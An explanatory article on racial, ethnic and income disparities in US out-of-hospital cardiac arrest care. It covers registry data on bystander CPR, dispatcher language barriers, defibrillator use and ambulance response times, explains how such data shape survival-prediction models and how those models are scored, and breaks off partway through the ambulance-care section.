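# Racial, ethnic and socioeconomic disparities in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest care and what they mean for predictive models

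## Cardiac arrest outside the hospital, the care it needs, and the tools that predict its outcome

In an out-of-hospital cardiac arrest, the heart of someone who is not in a hospital suddenly stops pumping. Blood no longer reaches the brain, and the person collapses, stops breathing or only gasps, and dies within minutes unless somebody intervenes. In 2025, American ambulance crews treated an estimated 271,641 people whose hearts had stopped for reasons other than injury. That estimate comes from the Cardiac Arrest Registry to Enhance Survival (CARES), the main US registry of these events. About one in ten patients in the registry left hospital alive.

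Survival after out-of-hospital cardiac arrest depends partly on the patient's age and health and partly on the help they get in the first minutes. Black, Hispanic and lower-income Americans often get less of that help. Researchers use records of this care to build models that predict who will survive, where arrests will happen and when a crew may reasonably stop resuscitation. If the care was unequal, the models are built on data that reflect that inequality. How much this distorts their predictions is harder to establish, and depends on what the care consists of, what gets recorded and how researchers score the predictions.

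### Why minutes matter

In a cardiac arrest, often confused with a heart attack, the heart stops pumping because its electrical signals fail. In a heart attack, a blocked artery starves part of the heart muscle, which begins to die, but the heart usually keeps beating (American Heart Association, *Cardiac Arrest vs. Heart Attack*, 2025). Heart attacks are a common cause of cardiac arrest, though most do not lead to one. Overdoses, choking, drowning and lung disease can also stop a heart. Studies of hospital and autopsy records suggest that only 30% to 60% of arrests not caused by injury have an underlying cardiac cause (Bray, Grasner and colleagues, *Cardiac Arrest and Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Outcome Reports*, 2024).

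An arrested heart can be in one of several electrical states. In ventricular fibrillation the lower chambers quiver without pumping, and in pulseless ventricular tachycardia they beat too fast to move blood. An electric shock can end either state and let a normal beat resume, so clinicians call these rhythms shockable. In asystole there is no electrical activity, and the heart monitor shows a flat line. In pulseless electrical activity the signals continue but the muscle does not pump. A shock does not help in either of these last two states. Patients whose first recorded rhythm is shockable survive more than four times as often as other patients.

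Fibrillation weakens as the heart muscle runs out of oxygen, and eventually the line goes flat. Chest compressions slow this by pushing some blood to the heart and brain. Kayanuma, Sagisaka and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the shockable rhythm and survival rate by dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, studied 107,669 people in Japan who had collapsed from a presumed cardiac cause in front of a bystander. Where nobody gave CPR, crews found a shockable rhythm in 22.7% of patients when they arrived within 7 minutes of the call, 16.9% at 8 to 10 minutes and 11.9% at 11 to 20 minutes. Where a dispatcher had coached a bystander through CPR by telephone, the shares were 25.4%, 23.3% and 19.7%. Each interval covers different patients, and people who get CPR may differ from people who do not. Still, the gap between the two groups remained after adjustment for age, sex, year and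 whether the bystander was a relative, and it widened with longer waits. The first rhythm on a patient's record therefore reflects both the patient's heart and how long help took to arrive.

Delay also makes the shock less effective. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, studied 3,723 Dutch patients with witnessed collapses who were in ventricular fibrillation. The first shock ended the fibrillation in 93% of cases when it came within 6 minutes of the emergency call, and in 75% when it came after more than 16. Each extra minute was associated with a 6% lower relative chance of surviving to discharge, which compounds to leave a patient with a little over half the original chance after ten minutes of delay. Al-Dury, Ravn-Fischer and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying the relative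 importance of predictors of survival*, found a similar decline in Sweden, where survival halved over the first ten minutes between collapse and the start of CPR. The comparison is rough because the Swedish study measured time to CPR rather than time to the first shock.

### The chain of care

Emergency physicians call the sequence of help for cardiac arrest the chain of survival. The American Heart Association's *Part 1* (2025), which summarizes its current resuscitation guidelines, merges four earlier chains into one with six links. CHEST Physician lists the links as early recognition and emergency activation, high-quality CPR, defibrillation, advanced resuscitation, post-cardiac arrest care, and recovery and survivorship.

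The first step is to recognise the arrest, and this often fails because half of all arrests are unwitnessed and about seven in ten happen at home. When someone calls 911, the call-taker has to work out from the caller's description that the heart has stopped, then talk the caller through chest compressions. The 2025 guidelines strengthened the recommendation on recognising an arrest by telephone. They also gave compression-only instructions for adults the highest grade of evidence, based on a meta-analysis of randomised trials.

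Bystander CPR is chest compressions, with or without rescue breaths, from someone who is not part of the 911 response. In 2025, 42.5% of patients got it. CARES excludes from that rate arrests that a 911 responder witnessed and arrests in nursing homes and healthcare facilities, where trained staff would normally give CPR. Patients who got bystander CPR survived more often, but the whole difference can't be attributed to compressions, because bystanders gave CPR in 50.6% of the arrests they witnessed and 36.0% of the unwitnessed ones, and people who collapse in front of a witness are already more likely to survive.

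A bystander may also fetch an automated external defibrillator (AED), a portable device that reads the heart rhythm and gives a shock if one can help. Bystanders applied an AED to 13.9% of people who collapsed in public in 2025, according to CARES's *2025 Data Highlights*.

Emergency medical services (EMS), the ambulance crews and the agencies that run them, respond next, though firefighters or police often arrive first. The median EMS response time was 7.6 minutes. Crews continue compressions, give shocks, manage the airway and inject drugs such as adrenaline. The 2025 guidelines advise them, in most cases, to treat patients where they lie rather than rush them to hospital with the heart still stopped. Crews must therefore judge when to stop trying to resuscitate a patient. In 2025, responders pronounced 43.4% of patients dead at the scene, and emergency departments pronounced another 10.2%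 dead (CARES, 2026).

About a quarter of patients live long enough to be admitted to a hospital. Doctors there may open a blocked coronary artery, support the patient's breathing and blood pressure, and control body temperature. Many patients stay unconscious, so doctors use scans, recordings of brain activity, blood tests and bedside examination to estimate whether they will wake. If the outlook seems hopeless, doctors and family may withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and the patient dies. Nearly six in ten patients admitted in 2025 died in the hospital. Studies rarely report how many such deaths followed a decision to stop treatment. Of 546 research articles that Bray and colleagues reviewed, only 1.3% reported treatment withdrawal.

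Survival varies widely with the circumstances of the arrest. The table gives the 2025 national figures from CARES (2026). Favourable neurological survival means leaving hospital with no more than moderate disability.

| Patients | Share of arrests | Survived to discharge | Favourable neurological survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 10.5% | 8.3% |
| Shockable initial rhythm | 18.4% | 29.0% | 25.2% |
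| Non-shockable initial rhythm | 81.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| Bystander witnessed the arrest | 37.9% | 16.1% | 13.0% |
| Nobody witnessed the arrest | 49.5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| At home | 71.5% | 8.9% | 6.8% |
| In public | 17.5% | 20.9% | 18.2% |
| In a nursing home | 11.1% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Bystander CPR* | 42.5% | 12.9% | 10.8% |
| No bystander CPR* | 57.5% | 7.7% | 5.8% |

*Excludes arrests that a 911 responder witnessed and those in nursing homes and healthcare facilities.

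### The registries and their shared definitions

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up CARES with Emory University in 2004. It started in Atlanta and now records 140,427 non-traumatic arrests a year in areas where a little over half of Americans live. Crews in those areas treated 79.9 arrests per 100,000 people in 2025, and the national estimate of 271,641 is extrapolated from that rate. The American Heart Association's *Updated CPR guidelines aim to save more lives* gives a larger figure of about 350,000 arrests a year, which is not limited to people whom crews treated. CARES staff also link each arrest to census data on the surrounding area, including household income, poverty, education, race and ethnicity. Researchers who use these data are therefore studying neighbourhood income, which may differ from the patient's own.

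Many older American studies rely on the Resuscitation Outcomes Consortium, a network of US and Canadian research sites that ran trials of resuscitation treatments and kept a registry of cardiac arrests. For example, *Conversion from Nonshockable to Shockable Rhythms and Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Outcomes* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2020) used its data on 24,849 adults who began in a non-shockable rhythm to examine whether a later change to a shockable one was linked to their outcomes.

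Registries can pool and compare their data because they use roughly the same definitions. These come from the Utstein template, which an international group of resuscitation experts first published in 1991 and Bray and colleagues most recently revised. The revision divides the data to record into core and optional items. "Resuscitation attempted" covers every patient to whom dispatched responders gave compressions, shocks or related emergency care, plus anyone who received a confirmed shock before those responders arrived. Bystander CPR includes CPR by an off-duty nurse or by a volunteer who answered a phone alert, but not by a dispatched police officer. The initial rhythm is the first one the monitor or defibrillator shows after someone attaches it, which may differ from the rhythm in which the arrest began.

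Return of spontaneous circulation (ROSC) means that the heart beats on its own again. Survival means being alive at hospital discharge or at 30 days. For brain function, most registries use the Cerebral Performance Category, a scale from 1 (good) through 4 (coma or vegetative state) to 5 (death), on which a 1 or 2 counts as favourable. Services compare themselves using the "Utstein" group, people who collapse in front of a bystander and have a shockable rhythm, because these patients have the best chance of survival. In 2025, 33.2% of them survived. Registries still differ in which cases they include, as some count only adults or only arrests with a presumed cardiac cause.

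Race and ethnicity are social categories recorded on a form, and the entries in these databases do not measure anything in the patient's body. CARES recorded 21.6% of its 2025 patients as Black, 9.7% as Hispanic or Latino, 52.9% as White and 11.4% as unknown. A finding that Black patients survive less often describes people recorded as Black and the conditions that go with being Black in the United States, from the neighbourhood to the hospital.

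### The kinds of prediction tool

Five kinds of tool use data like these.

- Survival scores estimate a patient's chance of leaving hospital alive, or alive with good brain function, and help clinicians judge a case or compare services that treat different patients.
- Termination-of-resuscitation rules tell ambulance crews when further effort is very unlikely to succeed, so that they may stop.
- Call-recognition software analyses an emergency call and alerts the call-taker to a probable cardiac arrest.
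- Incidence forecasts estimate where or when arrests will occur, so that agencies can plan ambulance cover and the placing of defibrillators.
- Models of hospital decisions predict whether a patient will get a treatment or have it withdrawn, and researchers use them to support those decisions or to study them.

Some predictive tools are already close to routine. CARES publishes a risk-adjusted survival rate that accounts for age, cause, location, rhythm and bystander CPR, as well as race and ethnicity. A recent forecasting model described in the CARES annual report predicts the daily number of arrests up to seven days ahead. The local poverty rate was among its strongest predictors other than weather.

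A predictor is a recorded fact that a model uses, and the outcome label is the result that its developers train it to predict. In the Swedish study, Al-Dury and colleagues used 16 predictors from 45,067 arrests, with 30-day survival as the label. They fitted a random forest, which combines the predictions of thousands of decision trees, and then scrambled each predictor in turn to measure how much worse the model became. Scrambling the initial rhythm worsened it by far the most, followed by age, early CPR, ambulance response time and the place of the arrest. None of the 16 predictors was race or income, but CPR and response time describe the help a patient got, and the initial rhythm partly reflects that help.

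### How to measure a model

Suppose a model estimates the probability of survival for each of 100 patients, and its users treat a probability of 20% or more as a prediction that the patient will live. The decision threshold is then 20%.

| | Survived | Died | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gave 20% or more | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Model gave less than 20% | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of survivors the model predicted would live, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of patients who died but were predicted to live, here 12 of 90, or about 13%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of patients predicted to live who did, here 8 of 20, or 40%.

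Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a model when the outcome is rare. The model is right about 86 of 100 patients, but predicting death for everyone would be right about 90. The Swedish model had an accuracy of 82.1% in a country where roughly 10% of patients survived, so readers cannot judge the model from that figure alone.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If users lowered it to 10%, the model might pick out 9 of the 10 survivors and 25 of the 90 patients who died. Sensitivity would rise to 90%, the false positive rate would double to about 28%, and the PPV would drop to 26%. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died. There are 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs here, and if the survivor has the higher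 score in 810 of them, the AUROC is 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A model can rank patients perfectly and still give the wrong probabilities, so calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates, needs to be checked separately. If the 20 patients above the threshold had an average predicted chance of survival of 40%, the model would predict 8 survivors, matching the 8 observed. If the average were 60%, it would predict 12, but the AUROC could be the same.

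The PPV also depends on the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in a group. In a second group of 100 where only 5 people survive, a model with the same sensitivity and false positive rate would predict survival for 4 of the survivors and about 13 of the people who die, so the PPV would fall from 40% to 24%.

The harm an error does depends on how people use the prediction. Suppose a crew used the first table as a stopping rule and ended resuscitation for everyone whose predicted chance of survival was below 20%. The prediction of death would be correct for 78 of those 80 patients (97.5%), but the other 2 would be a fifth of all the patients who would have lived.

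## Help before the ambulance arrives: emergency calls, bystander CPR and defibrillators

### The emergency call

Dispatchers in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, try to recognise a cardiac arrest over the telephone by asking whether the patient is conscious, whether the patient is breathing normally, and whether anyone is already doing CPR. If all three answers are no, the dispatcher offers to coach the caller through CPR. The breathing question is difficult because callers can mistake a dying person's gasps for normal breathing, and it is harder still for callers who have to answer in a second language.

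Bradley, Fahrenbruch and colleagues (2011), in *Bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, timed emergency calls for 971 King County arrests from 2004 to 2008. In 57 of them the dispatcher had noted a language problem, with comments like "broken English". Of those patients, 64.3% received bystander CPR, compared with 77.5% when the caller was fluent. Five of the 57 (8.8%) survived to discharge, compared with 151 of the other 914 (16.5%), but the study had only 22% power to detect a survival difference, so this one may be due to chance. The two groups were similar in age and initial rhythm, though the sample was too small for a statistical adjustment. The study also left out arrests that the dispatcher never suspected, where a language barrier could do the most harm.

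Delays were longer in metropolitan Phoenix, where researchers reviewed recordings of 3,398 calls from 2010 to 2013. The table compares King County and Phoenix with Los Angeles, which changed its script between two winters. The King County and Los Angeles figures are medians, while the Phoenix figures are averages. The times to first compression are for callers who went on to give CPR.

| Seconds from the start of the call | Arrest recognised, fluent callers | Arrest recognised, limited English | First compression, fluent callers | First compression, limited English |
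|---|---|---|---|---|
| King County, 2004–2008 | 50 | 84 | 163 | 237 |
| Phoenix area, 2010–2013 (Spanish speakers) | 87 | 161 | 174 | 291 |
| Los Angeles, early 2014, old script | 104 | 175 | 231 | 264 |
| Los Angeles, early 2015, new script | 70 | 102 | 179 | 200 |

The Phoenix gap is nearly two minutes without compressions. If survival halves over ten minutes without CPR, as it did in the Swedish data, a delay that long would reduce the number of survivors by roughly one in eight.

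The Los Angeles fire department shortened the wait by simplifying the questions it asks callers. In December 2014 it replaced the commercial question system it had used for 25 years with one that has fewer questions. Call-takers now skip anything the caller has already answered and treat a vague reply about breathing as a warning sign. *Comparison of Emergency Medical Dispatch Systems for Performance of Telecommunicator-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Sanko, Feng and colleagues, 2021) compared 597 calls from before and after the switch. Among callers with limited English, telephone-coached CPR rose from 7 of 26 arrests (27%) to 22 of 35 (63%). (The paper's text gives 28% and 69%, which doesn't match its own counts.) Among fluent callers, it rose from 50% to 60%. Call-takers used the telephone interpreting service about as often as before, so better translation is unlikely to be the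 reason.

The numbers are very small, and the call-takers knew that the change was under political scrutiny, which may have improved their performance for a while. Survival was similar, with 3 of the 26 patients leaving hospital alive under the old script and 4 of the 35 under the new one, but groups this small could hide a real improvement.

Some people may never reach a dispatcher. Callers with limited English made about 10% of the Los Angeles calls, though 19% of the city's residents have limited English. In Phoenix the reviewers found 39 calls with a Spanish-language barrier in just over three years, from a population in which they expected 286 arrests a year. English-speaking relatives or neighbours probably made some of the missing calls. But in a pilot survey, *Impact of Primary Spoken Language as a Social Determinant of Health*, nearly three-quarters of Spanish-speaking respondents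 said they would have some problem calling 911. They mentioned language, immigration status, cost and the fear of doing something wrong.

### Bystander CPR at home and in public

The fullest evidence on who gets bystander CPR comes from 110,054 adults in the CARES registry who collapsed in front of a witness between 2013 and 2019. The researchers chose witnessed arrests because bystanders can help most in these cases. They applied the exclusions CARES uses for its own bystander CPR rate and also left out patients with no recorded race. Race was reported by the patient or family where possible and otherwise by the ambulance crew. About a third of the remaining patients were Black or Hispanic.

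Black and Hispanic patients received bystander CPR less often than White patients, both at home (38.5% vs. 47.4%) and in public (45.6% vs. 60.0%). An ambulance crew member was the first to give compressions for 28.9% of Black and Hispanic patients and 21.0% of White patients.

The researchers then sorted arrests by the census tract where they happened, an area of roughly 1,200 to 8,000 residents.

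| Share receiving bystander CPR | Home, Black or Hispanic | Home, White | Public, Black or Hispanic | Public, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All witnessed arrests | 38.5% | 47.4% | 45.6% | 60.0% |
| Over 80% White residents | 43.8% | 49.1% | 50.6% | 61.8% |
| Integrated | 40.9% | 47.1% | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Over 50% Black or Hispanic residents | 37.3% | 43.4% | 41.7% | 55.6% |
| Median household income over $80,000 | 44.7% | 50.2% | 50.9% | 64.2% |
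| $40,000 to $80,000 | 40.8% | 47.1% | 47.3% | 58.8% |
| Under $40,000 | 33.8% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 57.0% |

White patients received bystander CPR more often than Black or Hispanic patients in every row of the table. Both groups received it less often in poorer neighbourhoods and in those with more Black or Hispanic residents. When the arrest happened at home, White patients in mostly Black or Hispanic areas received CPR about as often (43.4%) as Black or Hispanic patients in overwhelmingly White areas (43.8%). When it happened in public, the White patients received CPR more often (55.6% compared with 50.6%).

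Researchers usually report gaps like these as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A 47.4% probability of CPR gives odds of 0.474 / 0.526, or 0.90, and a 38.5% probability gives odds of 0.63. The ratio of the two is about 0.69. After adjustment for age, sex, year, cause of the arrest and whether the area was urban or rural, the ratio was 0.74 at home and 0.63 in public. The researchers describe the home result as a 26% lower likelihood of CPR, but it is 26% lower odds. Before adjustment, the probability of CPR at home was 19% lower.

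### Separating the patient from the neighbourhood

A national racial gap in bystander help can appear even if bystanders treat everyone in their own neighbourhood alike. Suppose two tracts each have 100 arrests, and bystanders help 50% of patients in the first and 30% in the second, regardless of race. If 20 patients in the first tract and 80 in the second are Black, and the rest are White, then bystanders help 10 + 24 = 34 of the 100 Black patients and 40 + 6 = 46 of the 100 White patients, a 12-point gap that comes entirely from where people live.

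The analysts of the CARES data therefore split the effect of race in two. A standard way to write such a model is:

log odds of CPR = a + W(x − m) + Bm + (other patient factors) + u

Here x is 1 for a Black or Hispanic patient and 0 for a White one, m is the share of Black and Hispanic patients in the cluster (one tract as served by one ambulance agency), and u lets each cluster have its own baseline. The coefficient B is the between-neighbourhood part, or how much less CPR everyone gets where more of the patients are Black or Hispanic. W is the within-neighbourhood part, which compares patients of different groups who collapsed in the same tract. In the invented example, W would be zero.

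The study's odds ratios measure the gap within neighbourhoods. They were below 1 in all six kinds of neighbourhood in the table, ranging from 0.74 to 0.82 for arrests at home and from 0.57 to 0.73 for arrests in public, so where patients live does not account for the whole gap. However, the estimates rely on a subset of the roughly 23,000 tracts in the data. Tracts averaged fewer than five arrests each, and those where every patient belonged to the same group contribute nothing to the within-neighbourhood estimate.

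Bystander CPR also varied widely between neighbourhoods. The median odds ratio, which compares two otherwise similar patients in two randomly chosen clusters, was 1.91 at home and 2.10 in public, so half of all such pairs would differ by at least that much. The odds of CPR can therefore differ more between two clusters than they do on average between racial groups.

### Why the public gap was a surprise

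The gap was wider in public, at 14 percentage points, than at home, where it was 9. The researchers had expected it to be smaller in public. At home the rescuer is usually a relative, and Black and Hispanic communities have had less CPR training. A station or a sports ground should have more people around, which makes it more likely that somebody knows what to do.

The gap in bystander CPR between Black and Hispanic patients and White patients was widest where the people nearby were likely to be strangers. In recreational facilities, bystanders gave CPR to 55.8% of Black and Hispanic patients and 74.4% of White patients. In airports, bus terminals and similar places, the figures were 48.3% and 69.6%, though only 509 arrests happened there. The gap was smaller in workplaces (53.2% and 61.8%), where the people nearby may be colleagues.

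Location explains little of the gap in bystander CPR. Black and Hispanic patients had 35% of their public arrests on a street or highway, compared with 26% for White patients, and streets had the lowest CPR rates for everybody. But if Black and Hispanic patients had collapsed in the same mix of places as White patients, and their CPR rate in each had stayed the same, about 48% would have received CPR instead of 45.6%, still 12 points below the share for White patients.

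The researchers suspect that conscious or unconscious bias leads some bystanders to see a collapsed Black or Hispanic stranger as a threat. Their data can't confirm this because the registry doesn't record the bystanders' race, how many people were present, or why anyone didn't help. If White patients collapsed in front of larger crowds, that would explain some of the gap.

### Neighbourhoods and training

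Earlier studies had mostly compared neighbourhoods rather than patients. A 2012 study of 14,225 arrests by Comilla Sasson and colleagues, as summarised by NEJM Clinician, found that bystanders gave CPR to 37% of patients in high-income White neighbourhoods and 18% in low-income Black ones. After adjustment, the odds of bystander CPR were about half as high in low-income Black neighbourhoods as in high-income White ones, and about two-thirds as high in low-income White neighbourhoods. Bystander CPR was also less likely in high-income Black neighbourhoods than in high-income White ones, so dividing neighbourhoods by income at $40,000 did not account for the racial difference.

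In *Variation in Bystander Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Delivery and Subsequent Survival*, Blewer, Schmicker and colleagues (2020) compared bystander CPR and survival across four bands of neighbourhoods, grouped by their share of Hispanic residents. They used 27,482 arrests that the Resuscitation Outcomes Consortium recorded from 2011 to 2015. Patients in neighbourhoods that were more than three-quarters Hispanic were 40% less likely to receive bystander CPR and 44% less likely to survive than patients in neighbourhoods that were less than a quarter Hispanic, according to the American Heart Association's *Bystander CPR less common in Hispanic neighborhoods* (2019). Those percentages appear to be reductions in odds. If 40% of patients in the comparison areas received CPR, 40% lower odds would mean a rate of about 29% in the mostly Hispanic areas, so patients there would be about 29% less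 likely to receive it. The distinction hardly matters for survival, because odds and probabilities are almost the same for rare events.

Some of these differences between places follow maps drawn in the 1930s, when the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded urban neighbourhoods for mortgage risk from A ("best") to D ("hazardous"), a practice now known as redlining. *Historical neighborhood redlining and bystander CPR disparities in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2024) matched those maps to 43,186 witnessed arrests in CARES. Bystanders gave CPR in 41.8% of arrests in areas once graded A and 35.8% in areas once graded D. The odds of bystander CPR were still 14% lower in D areas after adjustment for the patient's race and for the tract's present-day poverty and share of Black residents. This adjustment may hide part of redlining's effect, since redlining could have contributed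 to today's poverty and segregation. But the graders gave lower grades to areas that were already poor, so the maps may partly reflect disadvantage that existed before them.

Bystander CPR doesn't always become less common as a community's share of minority residents rises. *Social determinants of health and their associations with outcomes* reports on cardiac arrests in American children. Compared with communities where that share was over half, the odds of bystander CPR were 22% higher where it was 11% to 25%, but 12% lower where it was 5% or less. Many communities in that last group are presumably rural.

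Unequal training is the usual explanation for differences in bystander CPR between neighbourhoods, and the evidence that training is unequal is consistent but limited. About 90% of people who perform bystander CPR have had training. Blewer, Bigham and colleagues (2024), in *Gender, Socioeconomic Status, Race, and Ethnic Disparities in Bystander Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, reviewed 24 studies and found that people in neighbourhoods with lower income and education were less likely to have had CPR training, as were people in mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. Courses take money and time, and only 16% of the CPR training websites that one group checked had anything in Spanish. Most of the 24 studies were retrospective, however, and none was a randomised trial with real patients, so they are better evidence of where training is scarce than of how many rescues the scarcity prevents.

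Yip, Ong and colleagues (2011), in *Diffusion of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Training to Chinese Immigrants with Limited English Proficiency*, held focus groups in Seattle with 46 people. Six had taken a CPR course, and most of the others did not know what CPR was. Several thought it was better to call 911 and wait. They worried about breaking ribs and about being accused of doing CPR wrong if the patient recovered, and some believed they could not try it without a certificate. Most were willing to follow a dispatcher's instructions if the dispatcher spoke their language and explained what each step was for. These were volunteers from one community organisation, but the recorded calls show delays in getting the kind of help they wanted from dispatchers.

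### Does the CPR help everyone equally?

*Race and Sex Differences in the Association of Bystander CPR* (Chan, Girotra and colleagues, 2024) compared survival with and without bystander CPR within each group, using 623,342 witnessed and unwitnessed arrests from CARES between 2013 and 2022. Bystanders gave CPR to 31.3% of the Black patients and 42% of the White patients. Patients who received it survived more often in every group, but the difference was much smaller for Black patients.

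| Patients | Adjusted odds ratio for survival, bystander CPR against none | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Native American | 1.40 | 1.02–1.90 |
| White | 1.33 | 1.30–1.37 |
| Hispanic | 1.29 | 1.20–1.39 |
| Asian | 1.27 | 1.12–1.42 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.04–1.14 |
| Men | 1.35 | 1.31–1.38 |
| Women | 1.15 | 1.12–1.19 |

The highest figure was 1.41, for White men, and the lowest was 1.05, for Black women, with an interval that includes no benefit. Neighbourhood income and racial makeup did not change the pattern.

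HealthDay's *White men are most likely to survive a cardiac arrest* described Black adults as 9% more likely to survive with bystander CPR, but the 9% is an increase in odds. The difference is small here because survival is rare. For a patient with an 8% chance of surviving without CPR, the odds ratio of 1.33 for White adults raises the chance to 10.4%, and the odds ratio of 1.09 for Black adults raises it to 8.7%. The gains are 2.4 and 0.7 percentage points, so the benefit is more than three times as large for White adults, which is how a press release on the study, *Disparities found in survival benefits for people receiving bystander CPR* (2024), described it. This does not mean that White patients are three times as likely to survive. Among patients who received bystander CPR, Becker's Hospital Review's *Bystander CPR and survival association weaker for Black people, women* gives survival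 of 14.9% for White men, 11.2% for White women, 10.1% for Black men and 8.4% for Black women.

The small gain suggests that recruiting more bystanders may do little to close the survival gap. If the odds ratios measured the true effect of CPR, raising the bystander CPR rate for Black patients from 31.3% to the White rate of 42% would save fewer than one extra life per 1,000 arrests at an odds ratio of 1.09, and two or three at 1.33. Both estimates assume the same 8% starting chance of survival.

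In TCTMD's *Survival After Bystander CPR in OHCA Varies by Race/Ethnicity, Sex*, Paul Chan, the study's lead author, said none of the explanations his team considered for why bystander CPR helps some groups less was satisfying. One possibility is poorer technique. Hesitation about pressing hard on a woman's chest could weaken compressions, and Chan has never seen a training manikin with breasts in his years of recertifying in CPR. The registry records only whether a bystander gave CPR, not how deep or steady the compressions were.

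Differences in who started CPR, and how, may also help explain the gap in benefit. A trained relative who begins at once and a frightened one who begins minutes later on a dispatcher's instructions are both recorded as giving bystander CPR. If the delayed kind is more common among Black patients, CPR will appear to benefit them less. Chan told Healio's *Treatment effect of bystander CPR varies by race, sex* (2024) that the United States lacks data detailed enough to check this. The timing differences his team could measure were too small to explain the whole gap.

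Illness before the arrest is a third possible explanation, but reports of Chan's view on it conflict. Healio lists a greater burden of other disease in Black patients among his possible explanations, while TCTMD reports that he said the data did not support it. Racial bias looks unlikely as the main cause here because most arrests happen at home, where the person doing the compressions is family or a friend. This reasoning does not apply to the gap in public places.

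The study's results could also reflect which patients received CPR, since it was not assigned at random. If dispatchers in some places coach callers through CPR on patients who collapsed long before anyone found them, the CPR group there will include more patients with almost no chance of survival, and CPR will look less effective than it is. Adjustment can correct for this only as far as the registry records the difference. The odds ratios are best read as evidence that patients recorded as receiving bystander CPR have different chances of survival in different groups, for reasons that remain unclear.

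### Defibrillators

Bystanders use defibrillators less often than they perform CPR. *Assessing Attitudes and Perceptions of High-Risk, Low-Resource Communities Towards Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a study set in New York, reports that 4.6% of patients receive a shock from a bystander before the ambulance arrives. Someone has to know where a defibrillator is, reach it while the building is open and get back in time. Most arrests happen at home, where a defibrillator is rarely available.

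The evidence on neighbourhoods is thinner and less clear-cut for AED use than for CPR. Among American children, AED use fell steadily as a community's minority share rose. Minority share no longer had a significant effect once the model included the community's poverty and education, which suggests that the decline had more to do with disadvantage than with race as such. Among adults, *Sex Differences in Receipt of Bystander Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Blewer, Starks and colleagues, 2024) found that women who collapsed were less likely than men to receive bystander help, and that the neighbourhood's racial makeup made no significant difference to that gap.

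All these figures measure defibrillator use. They don't distinguish neighbourhoods that had no defibrillator from those that had one nobody fetched, and these problems need different remedies.

### New Zealand

New Zealand has universal healthcare and a very high rate of bystander CPR, so it is a useful test of whether the American pattern is inevitable. Todd, Hutchinson and colleagues (2026), in *Underuse of bystander defibrillation on females during out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, studied 9,377 adults who had arrests of presumed cardiac cause between 2019 and 2023. Bystanders gave CPR to 76.9% of them. Indigenous Māori patients had higher odds of receiving it than patients of European and other backgrounds, while patients from the most deprived fifth of areas had lower odds than those from the least deprived. The deprivation gap is in the same direction as in the United States, but the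 ethnic gap is reversed.

Deprivation affects the overall figures more because many of the arrests occur in deprived areas. About a third of the New Zealand patients lived in the most deprived fifth of areas, and 14% in the least deprived. *A national population-based study of patients, bystanders and contextual factors* reports that 35% of 23,979 witnessed arrests in France occurred in the most deprived fifth of areas.

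Bystanders gave a shock to 4.4% of the New Zealand patients, 5.4% of men and 1.9% of women. Ethnicity made no significant difference, but patients from the most deprived areas again had lower odds of receiving a shock. Patients who collapsed in public had more than ten times the odds of those who collapsed at home. The 4.4% is not comparable with the American AED figures from CARES, because the New Zealand registry counts only shocks bystanders delivered, while CARES counts every device a bystander attached, even if a shock could not help the patient's heart rhythm.

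Māori patients have not reached equal survival despite more help from bystanders. Earlier New Zealand research found that Māori had a higher rate of cardiac arrest, and lower odds of surviving it, than people of European and other backgrounds. Their lower odds must therefore come from their health before the collapse or from what happens once the ambulance arrives.

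## Ambulance and hospital care

Professional care can be unequal in two ways. An ambulance agency or hospital may give its Black, Hispanic or poorer patients less care than its other patients. Or it may treat everyone alike, while these groups depend more often on agencies and hospitals that give all their patients worse care. Both produce the same national gap, but they need different remedies, because fairer bedside decisions don't help patients whose hospital lacks a treatment altogether.

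Researchers separate differences within hospitals or ambulance agencies from differences between them by giving each hospital or agency its own baseline, called a random intercept. If the gap between patient groups nearly disappears with this adjustment, patients from different groups did about equally well within the same hospital, and most of the gap lay between hospitals. Researchers used a similar method to separate patient effects from neighbourhood effects in the bystander data.

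### How long patients wait for an ambulance

*A US National Study of the Association Between Income and Ambulance Response* (Hsia, Huang and colleagues, 2018) compared ambulance times for 63,600 cardiac arrests in 2014 across American ZIP codes ranked by household income. The last column of the table adjusts for whether the ZIP code was urban and for the day, hour and region.

| Average minutes | Richest quarter of ZIP codes | Poorest quarter | Extra time in the poorest quarter, adjusted |
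|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch to arrival (response time) | 8.2 | 9.1 | 0.3 |
| Arrival to departure | 18.7 | 21.9 | 2.8 |
| Departure to hospital | 10.5 | 12.0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 37.5 | 43.0 | 3.8 |

Response time matters most for survival, and the adjusted gap in response time between poor and rich ZIP codes is about 20 seconds. If each minute of delay lowers the relative chance of survival by 6%, as in the Dutch data on ventricular fibrillation, 20 seconds would lower it by about 2%. The unadjusted gap is 50 seconds. Much of the difference probably reflects rural distances, since 93% of the arrests in rich ZIP codes were in urban areas, compared with 61% in poor ones. The adjusted gap measures how much income matters among equally urban places, but patients in poor rural counties still face the additional delay.

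Crews arrived in under nine minutes for 78.1% of patients in the richest areas and 72.4% in the poorest, but after adjustment the difference was about one percentage point and could be due to chance. Times did not rise steadily as income fell, since the second-poorest quarter had slightly shorter total times than the richest.

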